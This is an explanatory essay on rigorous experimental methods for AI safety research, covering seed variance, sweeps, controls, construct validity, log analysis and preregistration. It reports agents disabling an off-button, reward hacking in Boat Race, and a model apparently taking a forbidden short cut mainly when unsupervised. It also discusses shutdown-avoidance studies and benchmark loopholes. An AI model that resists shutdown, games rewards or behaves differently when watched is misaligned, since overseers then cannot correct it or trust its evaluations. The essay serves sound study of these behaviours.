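### The geometric case against changing one setting at a time

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, used geometry to show how little of the parameter space researchers explore when they vary one parameter at a time. Suppose three parameters each range from 0 to 1, so that their possible combinations fill a cube. A researcher who starts at the centre and changes one parameter at a time can reach no further than the centres of the cube's faces, half a unit away. Every tested point therefore lies within the sphere that just touches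 the faces, and the corners, where all three parameters are extreme, lie outside it.

With three settings, the sphere fills about half of the cube. The share falls to 0.25% with ten settings (*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, 2017) and to about 0.03% with twelve (*The Beginning and the End*, 2013). Even these figures overstate how much is explored, because the tested points lie only on the lines through the centre, which leaves most of the sphere untested. Saltelli (2016) compares the result to total blindness about what a model does when all its inputs can vary.

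That comparison is too strong for some models. When the effects of the settings simply add up, changing one setting at a time reveals all of them, and *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* makes an exception for models proven to be linear. A hundred scattered points also don't fill a ten-dimensional cube, which has 1,024 corners. But they can land anywhere in it, including at combinations of two changes, which the one-at-a-time design can never reach however many values the researcher tries.

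It is less clear how often such combinations matter in reinforcement learning. Eimer and colleagues found almost no complex interactions between hyperparameters on two simple tasks, but they measured reward and varied only the learning method's settings. Unsafe behaviour often requires both an incentive from the environment and enough training to discover it, so interactions between environment and training settings are a more serious concern. Changing one setting at a time is still useful for finding bugs and explaining a particular change in results, because any difference must come from that setting. Researchers can do this and still sample combinations before claiming that a mechanism is robust.

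### Separating seed noise from the effect of a setting

Two combinations of settings may have different failure rates because of the settings or because of the seeds. A researcher can separate these causes by running several seeds per combination. Suppose a sweep covers 50 combinations with four seeds each. Within a combination, the failure rates have a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 percentage points), and the 50 combination averages have a variance of 61. Seeds alone would give those averages a variance of 100/4 = 25, so the settings contribute about 61 − 25 = 36, a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

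In a Sobol analysis, if every run has a new seed, two runs will differ even when the setting that changed has no effect, and the usual calculation will attribute the difference to that setting. If seeds cause half of all the variation, a setting with no effect will have a total index of about 0.5. One check is to include a dummy setting, such as a label that the training program ignores, and compare the other total indices with the dummy's. Averaging several seeds at each combination reduces the problem but requires more runs.

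The spread between seeds also varies with the settings. Eimer and colleagues found that it was often largest at settings with middling performance, and that some of the best individual runs came from settings that performed poorly on average. Picking the setting with the best single run would therefore often select an unstable one.

### Dividing a fixed number of runs

With a limited budget, every extra seed means fewer combinations. The best division depends on the claim. Let *m* be the number of combinations, *n* the number of seeds for each, *s* the standard deviation between seeds, and τ the standard deviation between the true averages of different combinations. The average failure rate over the whole range of settings then has a variance of

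τ²/*m* + *s*²/(*mn*)

For a fixed total of *mn* runs, the second term is constant, and the first is smallest when every run uses a different combination. The table shows the standard errors for 300 runs when *s* and τ are both 10 points.

| Division of 300 runs | Standard error of the average over the whole range | Standard error at one combination |
|---|---|---|
| 300 combinations, 1 seed each | 0.8 points | 10 points |
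| 30 combinations, 10 seeds each | 1.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 combinations, 30 seeds each | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

Running one seed per combination of parameter values is best for a claim about typical behaviour across the range, but researchers can't separate seed noise from the effects of the settings unless they repeat some combinations with different seeds. A claim about one recommended setting needs many seeds at that setting. Most researchers studying a safety mechanism want to make both claims, so it makes sense for them to first run widely scattered combinations with one or two seeds each, then add runs where the behaviour changes, and finally test the recommended setting on new seeds.

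If the full design is still too large to run, Patterson and colleagues recommend asking a narrower question instead of running a flawed version of the original. For example, a researcher could hold the learning method constant and make a claim only about the penalty and the frequency of button presses.

### Practice in agent-based modelling

Lee, Filatova and colleagues (2015), in *The Complexities of Agent-Based Modeling Output Analysis*, note that simulations of populations of simple actors leave many choices to the researcher, including how actors interact, how they learn, and the thresholds at which they change strategy. In a simulation of cautious and hasty firms, for instance, the researcher decides whether a firm copies its neighbours or the richest firm in the market. A sweep should include alternative rules like these as well as different values for numerical parameters.

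Lee and colleagues report that modellers often choose the number of runs for convenience, and that 100 or fewer is common. One method is to calculate the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for larger and larger sets of runs, and stop when it no longer changes. In their example, the coefficient is 0.42 with 10 runs, 0.28 with 500, and 0.21 with 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000, so 1,000 runs are enough.

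They warn that this method requires far too many runs when the mean is close to zero, so it is a poor choice for failure rates, which should be close to zero if a safety mechanism works. The power formula used for comparing training methods works better for differences in averages. Lee and colleagues tested it on a simple population model whose results had two peaks. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, the formula gave 64 runs per group, and repeated simulation showed that 65 were needed. A study that measures several outcomes needs enough runs for the outcome that requires the most.

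Many of these models run fast enough to make thorough sweeps realistic. If a simulation takes one second, the 4,500 combinations in the Sobol example take 12.5 hours with ten seeds each. But Lee and colleagues warn that with so many runs, even trivial differences can become statistically significant. The field's ODD protocol, a standard template for describing models, has made such studies more transparent, but they found that it still lacked specific guidance on how to analyse and present results.

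### A small study that varied more than the seed

In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) trained agents in toy environments to follow written rules and asked whether each rule had influenced their behaviour. In one gridworld, FrozenLake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. If it steps on an activation square, it must visit a reset square later. An agent can obey this last rule by visiting the reset square or by never stepping on the activation square, in which case the rule is never tested.

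Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards. When agents were rewarded only at the end of an episode, and only if they had obeyed all the rules, 44 of the 50 left the reset rule untested more often than comparable agents did. He then repeated the experiment with rewards a tenth as large and ten times as large, with a second learning algorithm, and with different learning rates and exploration schedules.

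These checks are sensible, because a result that vanished when all the rewards were multiplied by ten would be of little interest. However, the paper doesn't give separate figures for them, so readers can't tell how much the effect changed. It also describes no tests of combinations and limits the checks to FrozenLake. In a version of the off-switch gridworld, agents trained only on the task reward disabled the interruption in 47 of 50 runs, and agents trained with either of the other rewards never did. These runs are strong evidence that the result holds across seeds, but only at one group of settings.

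Another of his results shows why a sweep should include the length of training. In the Whisky-and-Gold gridworld, the agent can drink whisky on its way to the gold, which makes its later actions unreliable. After the standard amount of training on the task reward, only 27 of 50 agents fully satisfied the safety rule. With more training, the problem went away. In the off-button gridworld, longer training could have the opposite effect, by giving more agents time to learn that disabling the button increases their reward.

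### Mapping where a mechanism works

A researcher who finds that a penalty of 30 works should also report where it stops working. The table gives invented results for 12 combinations of penalty and button-press frequency, with 20 training runs for each. It shows the number of unsafe agents and the smallest penalty that would deter a perfect learner according to the formula 44*q* − *L*.

| Episodes with a button press | Threshold for a perfect learner | Penalty 0 | Penalty 10 | Penalty 20 | Penalty 30 |
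|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.2 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 17 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| 70% | 26.8 | 19 | 17 | 12 | 2 |

If the researcher reported only a penalty of 30 with presses in half of the episodes, readers would see 20 safe agents and no sign that the penalty could fail. The map shows that two agents learned to disable the button at the same penalty when presses were more frequent. It also shows that a penalty just above the threshold is unreliable. With a penalty of 20 and presses in half of the episodes, leaving the button alone scores only two points more than disabling it, and three agents still learned to disable it.

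Comparing the results with the calculated threshold helps to explain them. Agents that are unsafe above the threshold have learned badly, since they would score more by leaving the button alone. Agents that are safe below it have probably never found the higher-scoring route, so they may become unsafe with longer training. In many toy environments, a researcher can calculate the threshold before training any agents.

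To make a useful map of where a mechanism works, the researcher needs to define "works" beforehand, for example as at most 5% unsafe agents and a goal-reaching rate of at least 90%. Some mechanisms, such as Turner and colleagues' penalty for side effects, work only within a range of strengths, because the agent is unsafe if the mechanism is too weak and useless if it is too strong.

For hyperparameters such as the learning rate, Patterson and colleagues suggest spacing values by powers of two. They extend the range if the best result lies at its end, and add values where performance changes sharply between neighbours. Similarly, when testing a safety mechanism, the researcher should extend the range until the mechanism fails, then add values and seeds around the point of failure. If it never fails within the tested range, the researcher can report that range, but calling the mechanism insensitive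 to its settings requires a wide range, many intermediate values and possibly several environments.

The boundary is uncertain too. With 20 clean runs, the true share of unsafe agents could still be as high as 14%, so none of the combinations with a zero in the table has been shown to meet the 5% standard with 95% confidence. Showing that takes 59 clean runs per combination. A researcher who can't do that many runs for every cell can label each combination on the map as meeting the standard, failing it, or having too few runs to tell.

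## How can a study show what caused its result?

Researchers can use more seeds and wider sweeps to confirm that a safety mechanism has an effect and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose a penalty of 20 points in the off-button gridworld lowers the average failure rate from 85% to 15%. The penalty may have discouraged agents from disabling the button. Or it may have taught them early in training to stay out of dead ends, or left them moving too little to get anywhere. Each explanation would account for the same drop of 70 percentage points, so measuring the drop more precisely can't separate them. Researchers need control experiments, which change one possible cause and keep everything else the same.

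### The memory advantage that was mostly a clock

Reveron-Fonseca's agent with memory beat the memory-free agent by 25 percentage points and did better on 29 of 30 seeds, which suggests that it remembered where things were. But the agent with memory also had a network nearly four times as large and could keep track of the time.

Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained more agents to separate these differences. One had no memory but was as large as the agent with memory. Another was the same size and also received the time step as an input. A third had the full memory network, but the program erased its memory before every step. Each agent played 64 new maps four times. The scores are averages over 10 or 20 training seeds.

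| Agent | Weights | Receives the time step | Success on the new maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 11,367 | No | 95.0% |
| No memory, large | 11,399 | Yes | 91.7% |
| Memory erased at every step | 11,495 | Yes | 91.5% |
| No memory, small | 2,951 | Yes | 90.7% |
| Sees its last four observations | 11,381 | Yes | 74.2% |
| Memory erased at every step | 11,367 | No | 67.0% |
| No memory, large | 11,401 | No | 65.1% |
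| No memory, small | 2,919 | No | 61.9% |

On the ten seeds that all the agents share, the agent with memory led the small memory-free agent by 34 points. Making the memory-free network larger closed 9% of this gap, and then adding the time step closed another 78%, leaving 13% for anything else that memory does. These shares depend on the order of the changes, but the time step accounts for most of the gap either way. If it is added first, it accounts for about 84% and size for 3%.

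Before training these agents, Reveron-Fonseca wrote down a test for the memory explanation. The agent with memory had to score at least 15 points higher than the large memory-free agent that was given the time. It scored 3.3 points higher, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 6.0. The difference was statistically significant, so without the threshold he could have presented it as confirmation.

An ablation, which removes a component to see what changes, can show that an agent relies on the component but not what the agent uses it for. Erasing the memory lowered the score by 28 points, with a drop on all 20 seeds. When the agent with erased memory received the time step, it regained 24 of the 28 points, which suggests that it had used its memory mostly to keep track of time. The ablation alone would have been misleading, because it seemed to show that the agent won by remembering what it had seen.

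A badly tuned control could also have given the wrong answer. Reveron-Fonseca tried three learning rates for the large memory-free agent that received the time step, on seeds he used for nothing else. The agent's average success over all of training was 62% at the best rate and 12% at the worst. If he had used the worst rate, memory would probably have seemed to explain most of the gap.

### Controls for a safety mechanism

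The same approach works for the off-button penalty. The results below are invented, and the goal-reaching rate counts only episodes without a button press.

| Version | Failure rate | Goal-reaching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that never moves | 0% | 0% |
| Agent that moves at random | 6% | 3% |
| Trained without a penalty | 85% | 97% |
| Trained with a 20-point penalty for disabling the button | 15% | 95% |
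| Trained with a 20-point penalty for entering a different dead end | 60% | 94% |

The last version is a decoy in which the penalty is just as heavy, but disabling the button remains as profitable as before. The failure rate still falls by 25 points, so about a third of the 70-point effect may come from a general avoidance of dead ends. If a designer relied on the penalty in a world where the button stood in an open room, that third of the effect might disappear.

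The agent that never moves has a failure rate of zero, and real benchmarks can have the same problem. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, in which language models act as customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and outperformed an agent based on GPT-4o.

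Inactive agents also show what score to expect when an agent does no harm. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) scores how much an agent disturbs patterns in a grid, with a maximum score of 1. Some patterns change at random, so the score is about 0.1 even when the agent leaves them alone. A reader who didn't know this might mistake 0.1 for slight damage.

However, doing nothing can also cause harm. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) studies penalties that compare an agent's effects with what would have happened had it done nothing. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing would make the car run off the road, so such a penalty would not count a crash. The paper suggests following the road as a better comparison, but acknowledges that such comparisons are hard to define for tasks in general.

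These penalties have two components, a baseline state and a measure of how far the world has moved from it. A poor choice of either can give the agent a bad incentive, such as to prevent changes it did not cause. A researcher should replace or remove each component separately. If either component is enough by itself to produce the result, removing one at a time will make both look useless, so the study also needs a version with neither.

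Agents with and without the mechanism should have networks of the same size and the same training budget, but that budget can be counted in steps or episodes. In the off-button gridworld, an agent that leaves the button alone takes 10 steps in half of its episodes and 4 in the rest, an average of 7. An agent that disables the button always takes 14. In 200,000 training steps, the first agent plays about 28,600 episodes, twice as many as the second, which plays about 14,300. If they are given the same number of episodes instead, the second agent gets twice as many steps. If the result depends on which count is matched, the amount of training is part of the explanation.

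A study can also test the mechanism on a task where it should have no effect. If the supervisor never presses the button, leaving it alone earns 40 points and disabling it earns 36, so a perfect learner has no reason to disable it even without a penalty. If adding the penalty noticeably lowers the goal-reaching rate, it must be doing something other than removing the incentive to disable the button. Reveron-Fonseca planned but did not run a similar check, a version of his task in which the agent sees the whole grid and memory shouldn't help.

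Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, propose a control of this kind for studies of language models. In some studies, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes avoids shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving the model equally contradictory but harmless instructions, such as telling it to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers as often with these, the shutdown result may show only how models handle conflicting instructions.

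### Whether the score measures safety

Even when a researcher has found what lowers a score, the score may not measure safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses the standard term "construct" for the attribute a score is meant to measure. Construct validity is how well the score measures it. In the off-button gridworld, the construct is whether an agent lets people switch it off, and the score is how often it disables the button.

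*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a score can be perfectly repeatable and still not measure what it is meant to measure, so repeating the test can't establish construct validity. An agent that never moves, for example, will score 0% every time. Comparing scores gives better evidence. If the failure rate measures acceptance of shutdown, agents that do badly on it should also do badly in other off-switch environments (convergent validity). The failure rate should not simply track a different attribute, such as navigation skill (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both tests to 56 AI benchmarks, including safety benchmarks.

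Researchers also need to define the attribute before they can check a score against it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed based their definitions or measures on an established framework, external regulations or social standards.

An agent can get a good safety score through incompetence, so researchers should report the goal-reaching rate beside the failure rate rather than combine the two into one number. In *SafeLife*, the penalty for side effects almost always lowered performance, so a reader needs both figures to judge whether the gain in safety was worth the loss in performance.

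A competent agent may also look safe because it never meets the hazard, like Bacchiani's agents, which obeyed the reset rule by avoiding the square that activates it. In the off-button gridworld, an agent may never have found the dead end. Researchers can test for this by starting some evaluation episodes one step from the button. If the agent disables it from there, the low failure rate in ordinary episodes was due to a lack of opportunity.

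An agent may also do the right thing because it misread the scene. For example, one language model entered an interruption tile by mistake. A score that records only whether the agent entered the tile can't distinguish this mistake from accepting interruption.

Failure on a capability test can also have more than one cause. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) notes that if no agent passes a task, the agents may lack the ability, or the instructions or the automatic checker may be faulty. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that they had underestimated models' hacking ability because the test counted the models' refusals of some tasks as failures.

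### Reading individual episodes

Summerfield and colleagues describe how several teams in the 1970s believed they had taught apes to use sign language, until closer study overturned their research. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see, which he could not have learned by counting Nim's correct signs.

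Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue for the same practice in AI. Log analysis is the systematic study of what an agent received, what it did at each step and how the test scored it. They examined the airline part of τ-bench with 13 language models, measuring how reliably each model passed a task in all five attempts. They looked for suspicious patterns, such as tasks that almost every model failed. They also had two language models review the logs, and checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had faults, including ambiguous instructions and answer keys that broke the airline's policy. Without those tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

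The faults are well documented, but the review method partly explains the size of the increase. The reviewers looked only for runs wrongly marked as failures, so removing the tasks they found was likely to raise the score. They could not find runs wrongly marked as successes, such as those of Zhu and colleagues' empty-response agent. A safety study has to look for both kinds of error, and counting an unsafe run as safe is the more dangerous one.

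The logs also showed differences that were not visible in the overall scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly overall, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often when a simulated customer pressed for an exception to the rules.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding what the analysis is for, checking that the logs are complete, writing explicit rules for labelling behaviour, and comparing the labels with the scores. People should check automatic labels on logs that were not used to write the rules. In the airline study, the two language models caught over 90% of the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. People also disagree with each other. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand, and the two teams reached different verdicts on nine.

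This is much easier in a gridworld, where a complete log contains only the map, the agent's position, its action and the state of the button at each step. The log is especially useful in the off-button gridworld because half of the episodes end after four steps. In those episodes, an agent on its way to the goal gets the same score as one that has spent four steps walking into a wall. A researcher could replay every episode in which the agent disabled the button and a random sample of those in which it didn't, labelling each "heading for the goal", "wandering" or "stuck". If most of the supposedly safe episodes are labelled "wandering" or "stuck", the penalty has mainly produced agents that can't navigate.

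### Written plans and sealed tests

Controls and logs give researchers more results to choose from, which makes it easier to find a convincing explanation by chance. Researchers can limit this freedom through preregistration, which means publicly committing to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an arbitrary number influences language models' later estimates, as it does people's. Depending on which versions a researcher reported, the models could appear to have the human bias, no bias or the opposite bias.

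In Vaccaro's template, researchers state the exact models, settings and prompts, the main measure, the statistical test, the rule for interpreting it, and the rules for excluding data. They also report how many versions they tried beforehand, since a setting chosen because it gave the expected result in a pilot is likely to give it again. A plan can allow for changes if it states the conditions in advance. In the off-button gridworld, the researcher might write that the penalty must lower the failure rate by at least 30 percentage points more than the decoy does, and that they will double training if fewer than 90% of the agents without a penalty learn to reach the goal.

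A sealed test set protects the final comparison, much as separate test seeds do after tuning. Reveron-Fonseca set aside his 64 new maps and opened them only after finalizing the analysis. His software recorded a digital fingerprint of the analysis and would not reopen the maps for a different analysis.

He also labelled which results followed the plan. He added the large memory-free agent without the time step only after looking at 46 of the 80 main runs, so he treats comparisons with it as exploratory. The 78% figure depends on that agent, which is a reason for some caution about the exact share. But chance is unlikely to explain the effect of adding the time step, which improved the score by 26.6 points and helped on all ten seeds. The 3.3-point result was a planned test. He did not register the plan on a public platform, so readers have to rely on his own records of when he wrote it.

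Such labels are rare in research on new methods. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 115 biostatistics articles that tested statistical methods, 87% of them using only simulated data. None described any of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and 92% tested a method that the same article proposed. Lange and colleagues argue that the first test of a new method by its inventors is nearly always exploratory, because they favor the method and have often used the test cases to develop it. The same reasoning applies to a paper that introduces both a safety mechanism and the gridworld used to demonstrate it.

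### Whether preregistration hampers exploration

Many important findings about AI systems began as surprises, and critics worry that compulsory preregistration would discourage the unplanned work that produces them. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore under preregistration, as long as they label the work as exploratory. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) takes the same view of research on language processing and would not require a plan for exploratory work at all. On that view, researchers would not need a plan to demonstrate that a failure can happen.

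*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), written as a dialogue, raises the worry that if preregistration becomes prestigious and helps papers get accepted, supervisors will steer students towards safe, confirmatory projects, even though exploratory ones are still allowed. Labels can't prevent this, because it depends on whether reviewers value exploratory papers. The conflict is milder for toy environments than for most sciences, because the same researcher can often do both exploratory and confirmatory work. Reveron-Fonseca's 128 runs with controls took about 24 hours on a laptop, so someone who finds a surprising result one week can write a plan and test the result on new seeds the next.

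That speed also makes cheating easy, since a researcher could finish the runs overnight and register the plan for them in the morning. One safeguard is to state in the plan that the training seeds will come from a public random number drawn after the registration date, such as a lottery result. Anyone can then check the seeds, which the researcher could not have known when registering the plan.

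## What changes when the agents are language models?

Researchers can fix the training seeds in advance only if they train the agents themselves. In many studies of language models, a company has already trained the model, and the researcher only sends it a written description of the toy world and records its replies. Papers still report results over several "seeds", but these seeds vary different things from the training seeds of a gridworld agent.

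### Where a finished model's behaviour varies

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn, and at a temperature of 0 the program always takes the most probable token. In tasks with many steps, a program called a scaffold passes the model's actions to the environment or to software tools and adds the results to the text.

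Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary when the set-up stays the same. They ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, making 60,000 attempts in total. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A gain of 2 or 3 points in a paper that reports a single run could therefore be due to luck.

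Setting the temperature to 0 didn't eliminate the variation between runs. With one scaffold, Qwen3-32B still solved from 19.8% to 25.2% of the problems, depending on the run. Rounding differences are one cause, and they can vary with the number of requests a server processes together. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then continued with "search" and the other with "check", which led to different first commands. One run solved the problem, and the other put its new code in the wrong place and failed.

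Temperature also affects the average score. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1 but 20.4% at 0, with the same scaffold. A researcher who chooses 0 to make a safety test more repeatable may therefore measure behaviour that users will never see. Testing at the temperature people will use makes more sense.

The averages also don't show how much the problems differ. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved a problem on a single attempt 34.4% of the time. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the problems at least once and 15.5% all five times. If every attempt at every problem had a 34.4% chance of success, those figures would be 88% and 0.5%. The model must therefore solve some problems reliably and others almost never. A safety study can similarly report the share of situations in which an agent misbehaves at least once in five attempts.

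The wording of the prompt is another source of variation. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes that didn't affect the meaning, such as different spacing, punctuation or capitalization, shifted scores substantially. Suppose a researcher writes the off-button gridworld as text, and the model's failure rate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across equally reasonable wordings. A thousand episodes with one wording would estimate the failure rate for that wording to within about 1 point, but the uncertainty about the average failure rate across such wordings would still be about 15 points. A hundred episodes with each of ten wordings would reduce that uncertainty to about 5 points with the same total number of episodes.

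Results also depend on how much of the conversation the scaffold gives the model. The model's weights don't change during an episode, so information from earlier messages carries over only if the scaffold includes it in the prompt. Some scaffolds keep everything, while others drop or summarise older messages. Bjarnason and colleagues tested only scaffolds that keep everything, so their figures don't include any variation that summarising might add.

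Limits on tokens, steps and tools can also change a result. A model that runs out of tokens while reasoning takes no action. In the off-button gridworld, it would never disable the button, and a scoring program that doesn't check for unfinished runs would count it as safe. The scaffold matters too. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, tested each model in two scaffolds and reported the higher score on each benchmark. That is a reasonable way to show what a model can do, but a safety study should report both scores, or at least the worse one.

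Finally, a model that runs on a company's servers can change during a study. The company may update the weights, the hidden instructions or the serving software without changing the model's name. If a researcher tests one safety instruction in March and another in May, such an update could produce the entire difference in results. Alternating between the two instructions within the same hours avoids this. Repeating a fixed set of test prompts at the start and end of the study can reveal large changes, though small ones may be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Researchers who download a model's weights and run them on their own machines can rule out changes to the weights.

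### A test seed does not repeat the training

When a researcher tests a trained model with five seeds, the weights stay the same, and the seeds affect only token sampling and random events in the environment. The researcher can't learn from these runs how the results would have differed if the company had trained the model again.

| What the researcher repeats | What changes | What the results can describe |
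|---|---|---|
| Episodes with new test seeds | Token draws and random events in the environment | This model with this prompt |
| The test with new wordings | The prompt as well | This model across prompts of this kind |
| Fine-tuning with new training seeds | The random choices made during fine-tuning | The effect of this fine-tuning on this starting model |
| The test on models from several developers | The training data, methods and starting weights | How common the behaviour is among models |

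Fine-tuning is further training of a model already pretrained on a large body of text. Most studies that report several training seeds for a language model repeat only the fine-tuning, because pretraining costs far more. This may understate how much models vary. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes earlier work on reward models, which score other models' answers. Groups of reward models with different pretraining seeds were harder to exploit than groups with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning seeds, probably because models with the same pretraining share more of their errors.

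### The safety gridworlds as text

Çağatan and Zhao published the fullest study so far of language models in DeepMind's nine safety gridworlds. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, and the "Thinking" and "Instruct" versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The Thinking version reasons at length before it answers, unlike the Instruct version. All four models date from 2025, so their scores may not describe current models.

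Each model played 100 episodes of each environment, 20 with each of five seeds, and each episode lasted at most 50 steps. At every step, the model received the grid as text, its own symbol, the four possible moves and its last four observations and actions. The prompt didn't mention a goal, a reward or a safety rule. Çağatan and Zhao withheld these because the gridworlds have been public for years, and a model that recognised them might imitate the safe behaviour described in its training data.

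The table shows the average hidden and observed rewards in three of the environments.

| Model | Boat Race, hidden | Boat Race, observed | Absent Supervisor, hidden | Absent Supervisor, observed | Off-switch, hidden | Off-switch, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −14.0 | −19.0 | 0.4 | 14.8 | −45.9 | −46.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.7 | 9.4 | 13.4 | 28.1 | −17.8 | −33.4 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | −9.1 | −19.9 | 5.4 | 22.5 | 30.4 | −8.9 |
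| Qwen3 Thinking | 48.4 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 25.8 | 41.3 | −1.6 |

The published results for each seed confirm that differences between seeds reflect only variation between episodes. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini's hidden reward had a standard deviation of about 9.4 points between episodes. With 20 episodes per seed, the seed averages should therefore have a standard deviation of about 9.4/√20, or 2.1 points, by chance alone. The actual figure for the five seeds was 1.7 points. The study has 100 episodes from one model, and dividing them into five seeds adds no information.

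A hundred episodes are enough to support some conclusions. In Boat Race, Qwen3 Thinking beat GPT-5-mini by 36 points of hidden reward, and chance differences between episodes explain only about 1 point, so the two models clearly behave differently with this prompt. But four models are too few to show whether models that reason at length do better in general.

The results are also weaker evidence of reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers didn't want) than Çağatan and Zhao suggest. A boat that shuttles over one arrow for 50 steps earns an observed reward of 25 and a hidden reward of 0. GPT-5-mini earned less observed reward and more hidden reward than that. In the episode the paper illustrates, it started looping only after step 36, and it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. None of the four models earned both a high observed reward and a low hidden one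 in Boat Race. Since the prompt didn't mention the reward, a simpler explanation is that three of the models didn't infer the task.

A change to the prompt supports this explanation. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3 Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. This closed 54% of the gap with Qwen3 Thinking, which had no such instruction, though they emphasise the remaining gap and conclude that the prompt isn't the main problem. Qwen3 Thinking also had a higher token limit, 16,000, because it needed more tokens to finish reasoning. Giving Qwen3 Instruct the same limit barely changed its score (−10.2), so the limit doesn't explain the gap.

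In Absent Supervisor, every model's observed reward was much higher than its hidden reward. The two differ only in that the hidden reward deducts 30 points when a model takes the short cut unsupervised, so GPT-5-mini's gap of 14.7 points means that it did this in about 49 of its 100 episodes. The supervisor is absent about half of the time, so this was almost every unsupervised episode. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models also took the short cut when the supervisor was present, so they were ignoring a tile that nobody had explained to them rather than taking advantage of the supervisor's absence.

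Qwen3 Thinking had the best hidden reward in the off-switch environment. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it mistook the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect. It moved straight onto the tile and, when frozen there, concluded that the item "must have been picked up". It therefore got a nearly perfect score for accepting interruption without understanding that it could be interrupted. Changing the letter on the tile, or explaining what the tile does, would be an easy way to test whether the good behaviour depends on this mistake.

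### Training on the observed reward

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four sizes of an older model, Qwen2.5, on four of the environments, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights (1.5B to 14B). They used GRPO, a learning method that runs a group of episodes from the same starting point and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. In these runs the observed reward does influence behaviour, so they are a much better test of reward hacking.

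In Boat Race, the 7B and 14B models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, almost exactly what the shuttling boat earns. Before training, the 7B model had scored −24 and −23 respectively. Training therefore opened a gap between the two rewards, but it also improved the model's behaviour by the designers' own measure, the hidden reward.

The number of runs limits what these results show about the training method. The table gives exact 95% intervals for the share of runs that would end the same way.

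| Result | Runs | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model learns the Boat Race loop | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 7B model learns the short cut in Absent Supervisor, while the other run stalls | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| 14B model reaches the goal in Island Navigation | 1 of 3 | 0.8% to 91% |

The loop appeared in all three runs at 7B, so it isn't a rare accident at that size, but up to about 70% of runs could still avoid it. It appeared at all four model sizes, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger. This training method can easily produce the loop, though its exact rate is uncertain.

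The single successful 14B run is much harder to interpret. In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without walking into water. The smaller models learned to head for the water, probably because entering it ends the episode and a short episode loses fewer points than a long one spent wandering. One 14B run learned to reach the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum. Çağatan and Zhao are right not to conclude that a larger model solves the problem. The results are equally weak evidence that size doesn't help, since a method that succeeds in 80% of runs could still produce only one success in three runs.

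The 14B runs on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor were expensive, and Çağatan and Zhao stopped them after more than 100 training steps, before they had converged. The runs show what a model can learn by that point, but not what it would do after full training. A model that is still improving on Boat Race might yet discover the laps.

In Absent Supervisor, the unfinished 14B runs may contain an overlooked finding. An agent that always takes the short cut loses 30 points in half of its episodes, so its observed reward can't average more than 35, even before step penalties. The 14B model reached about 40, so it must often have avoided the short cut. Its hidden reward was about 25, and the 15-point gap means that it took the short cut in nearly every unsupervised episode. These two figures are possible together only if the model mostly avoided the short cut when the supervisor was present and took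 it when the supervisor was absent. The 7B model's observed and hidden rewards, about 25 and 10, are consistent with always taking the short cut.

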